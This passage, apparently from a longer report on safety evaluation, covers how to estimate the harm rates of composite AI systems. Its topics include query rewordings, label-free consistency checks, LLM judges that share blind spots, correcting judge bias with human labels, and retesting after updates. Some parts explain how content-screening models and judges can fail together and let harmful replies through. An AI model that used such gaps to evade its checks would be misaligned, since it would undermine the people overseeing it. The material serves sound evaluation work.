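The wording of a query mattered as much as the number of times it was repeated. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 innocent rewordings of each query, and these often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the worst rewording. It may therefore be better to divide a fixed number of answers among several wordings of each request than to collect thousands of answers to a single wording.

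### Finding shared errors without labels

All of these counts require someone to decide which answers are harmful, but most of a live product's traffic has no such labels. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without knowing any of the right answers, that two models share some errors. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. Exactly one is true, so if each model accepts both claims, the two models have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, and the true rate of shared error can't be lower.

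Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim. The shared error rate is 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4, both models reject the true claim, and without labels these pairs look the same as pairs that both models got right.

The floor therefore misses consistent errors, so a floor of zero is no evidence that two models are safe to combine. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the floor caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset. It works worst for models trained to be consistent, which rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

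Gorbett and colleagues tested factual and reading questions, but a company could try the same check on models that screen content. It could separately ask each model whether the rules allow a reply and whether they forbid it. If two models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, but the company wouldn't know whether they would have let a harmful reply through or blocked a harmless one. The check also fails if the rules are too vague for either answer to be clearly right.

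### When the judges share the system's blind spots

Companies often use language models to grade test answers because human graders are slow and expensive. A model judge may miss the same harms as the system it grades, especially if the two were trained on similar data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge from the same family as the model it grades may share its knowledge gaps, so their errors can reinforce each other.

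This makes a composite system look better than it is, because the remaining harmful answers are those that every member failed to recognise. In the 600-prompt example, all three models fail on 12 prompts, and A also fails on 18 that at least one other model handles safely. Suppose a judge catches 60% of the harmful answers to the 12 shared prompts and 95% of those to the other 18. The measured failures would be about 24 for A and 7 for the veto, a reduction of 70%. The real reduction, from 30 to 12, is 60%.

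Adding more judges doesn't remove a bias that they share, and Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found, for example, that model judges' ratings of a reply's wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Using another type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were also correlated with those of models built specifically to make decisions.

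Using several judges can also make a small test look like a large one. Ten judges who each mark the same 100 prompts produce 1,000 votes on only 100 prompts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* repeatedly drew sets of 100 comparisons and tested whether one group of replies was better than another. On one subject, counting every vote separately produced a statistically significant result in 79% of the sets, while counting each comparison once did so in 52%. On two other subjects, the counting method made almost no difference.

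A sample of answers labelled by people can correct a judge's bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the sample to estimate how often the judge is right about each kind of answer, and then adjust its total. Applied to harm, the formula is:

true harm rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 3% of a system's replies. Measured against human labels, the judge catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. The corrected harm rate is (3 − 2) / (80 − 2), or about 1.3%, less than half of the 3% it flagged.

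When harm is rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, the corrected harm rate would be 2.5%, and at 3% it would be zero. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 human-labelled safe replies. Lee and colleagues' example needs about 200 labels to get an interval ten points wide, which is good enough for comparing chatbots that are right 70% of the time but too wide for measuring a harm rate of 1%.

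When harms are rare, it may be better to have people check every reply that the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. The judge flags 300 of 10,000 replies, and people confirm that 100 of those 300 are harmful. They also read 1,000 of the 9,700 unflagged replies and find 3 harmful ones, which implies about 29 among all 9,700. The estimated harm rate is again 1.3%. Almost all of the uncertainty now comes from estimating the number of missed harms from those 3 replies, and the exact interval for that number runs from 6 to 85. The company can narrow the interval by reading more of the unflagged replies.

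The labeled answers should come from the system under test. Sharing one set of labels across several models is risky, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), because the judge may be more accurate on one model's answers than another's. In the 600-prompt example, labels on A's answers alone would overstate how well the judge catches the veto's failures.

Human labels can correct even a bias that every judge shares. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulated panels of 20 judges that were all biased in the same direction and combined their ratings with 100 or 400 human labels. The estimates were noticeably worse only when the judges were near-copies and measured something different from what people care about. In the worst case, with 400 labels, the error was about twice that of a panel of independent judges.

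### Testing again after a change

A composite system can change even when its maker changes nothing. *AI Assurance* (2026) notes that providers don't always announce updates to the models they host, and that they retire versions within 12 to 18 months of release. An update could make one member safer but the whole system less safe, for example if that member used to catch the others' failures and now makes the same mistakes.

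To reduce testing, *QUIVER* (2026) proposes retesting only what a change is likely to affect. After changing one component, a team measures how much its output has shifted on a fixed set of inputs, and retests a later component only if the shift exceeds a set limit. This is sensible for general quality but risky for rare harms. In the 600-prompt example, β would double if the models failed together on 12 more prompts. The other 588 answers might not change, so the measured shift could stay below the limit.

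Checks on the new component alone also miss some problems. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software upgrades for AI agents with physical bodies. An automatic check before activation stopped 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and let all 18 harmless ones through. The other six faulty upgrades scored close to the threshold. To deal with them, the system relied on later trials, monitoring and the ability to undo an upgrade.

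A company can rerun its 600 prompts after each update and compare the answers one by one, which shows small changes more clearly than comparing two overall failure rates. But if it adjusts the system to fix the failures it finds, those prompts no longer test how the system handles new requests. Each round of testing therefore needs some prompts from categories of harm that nobody has used before.
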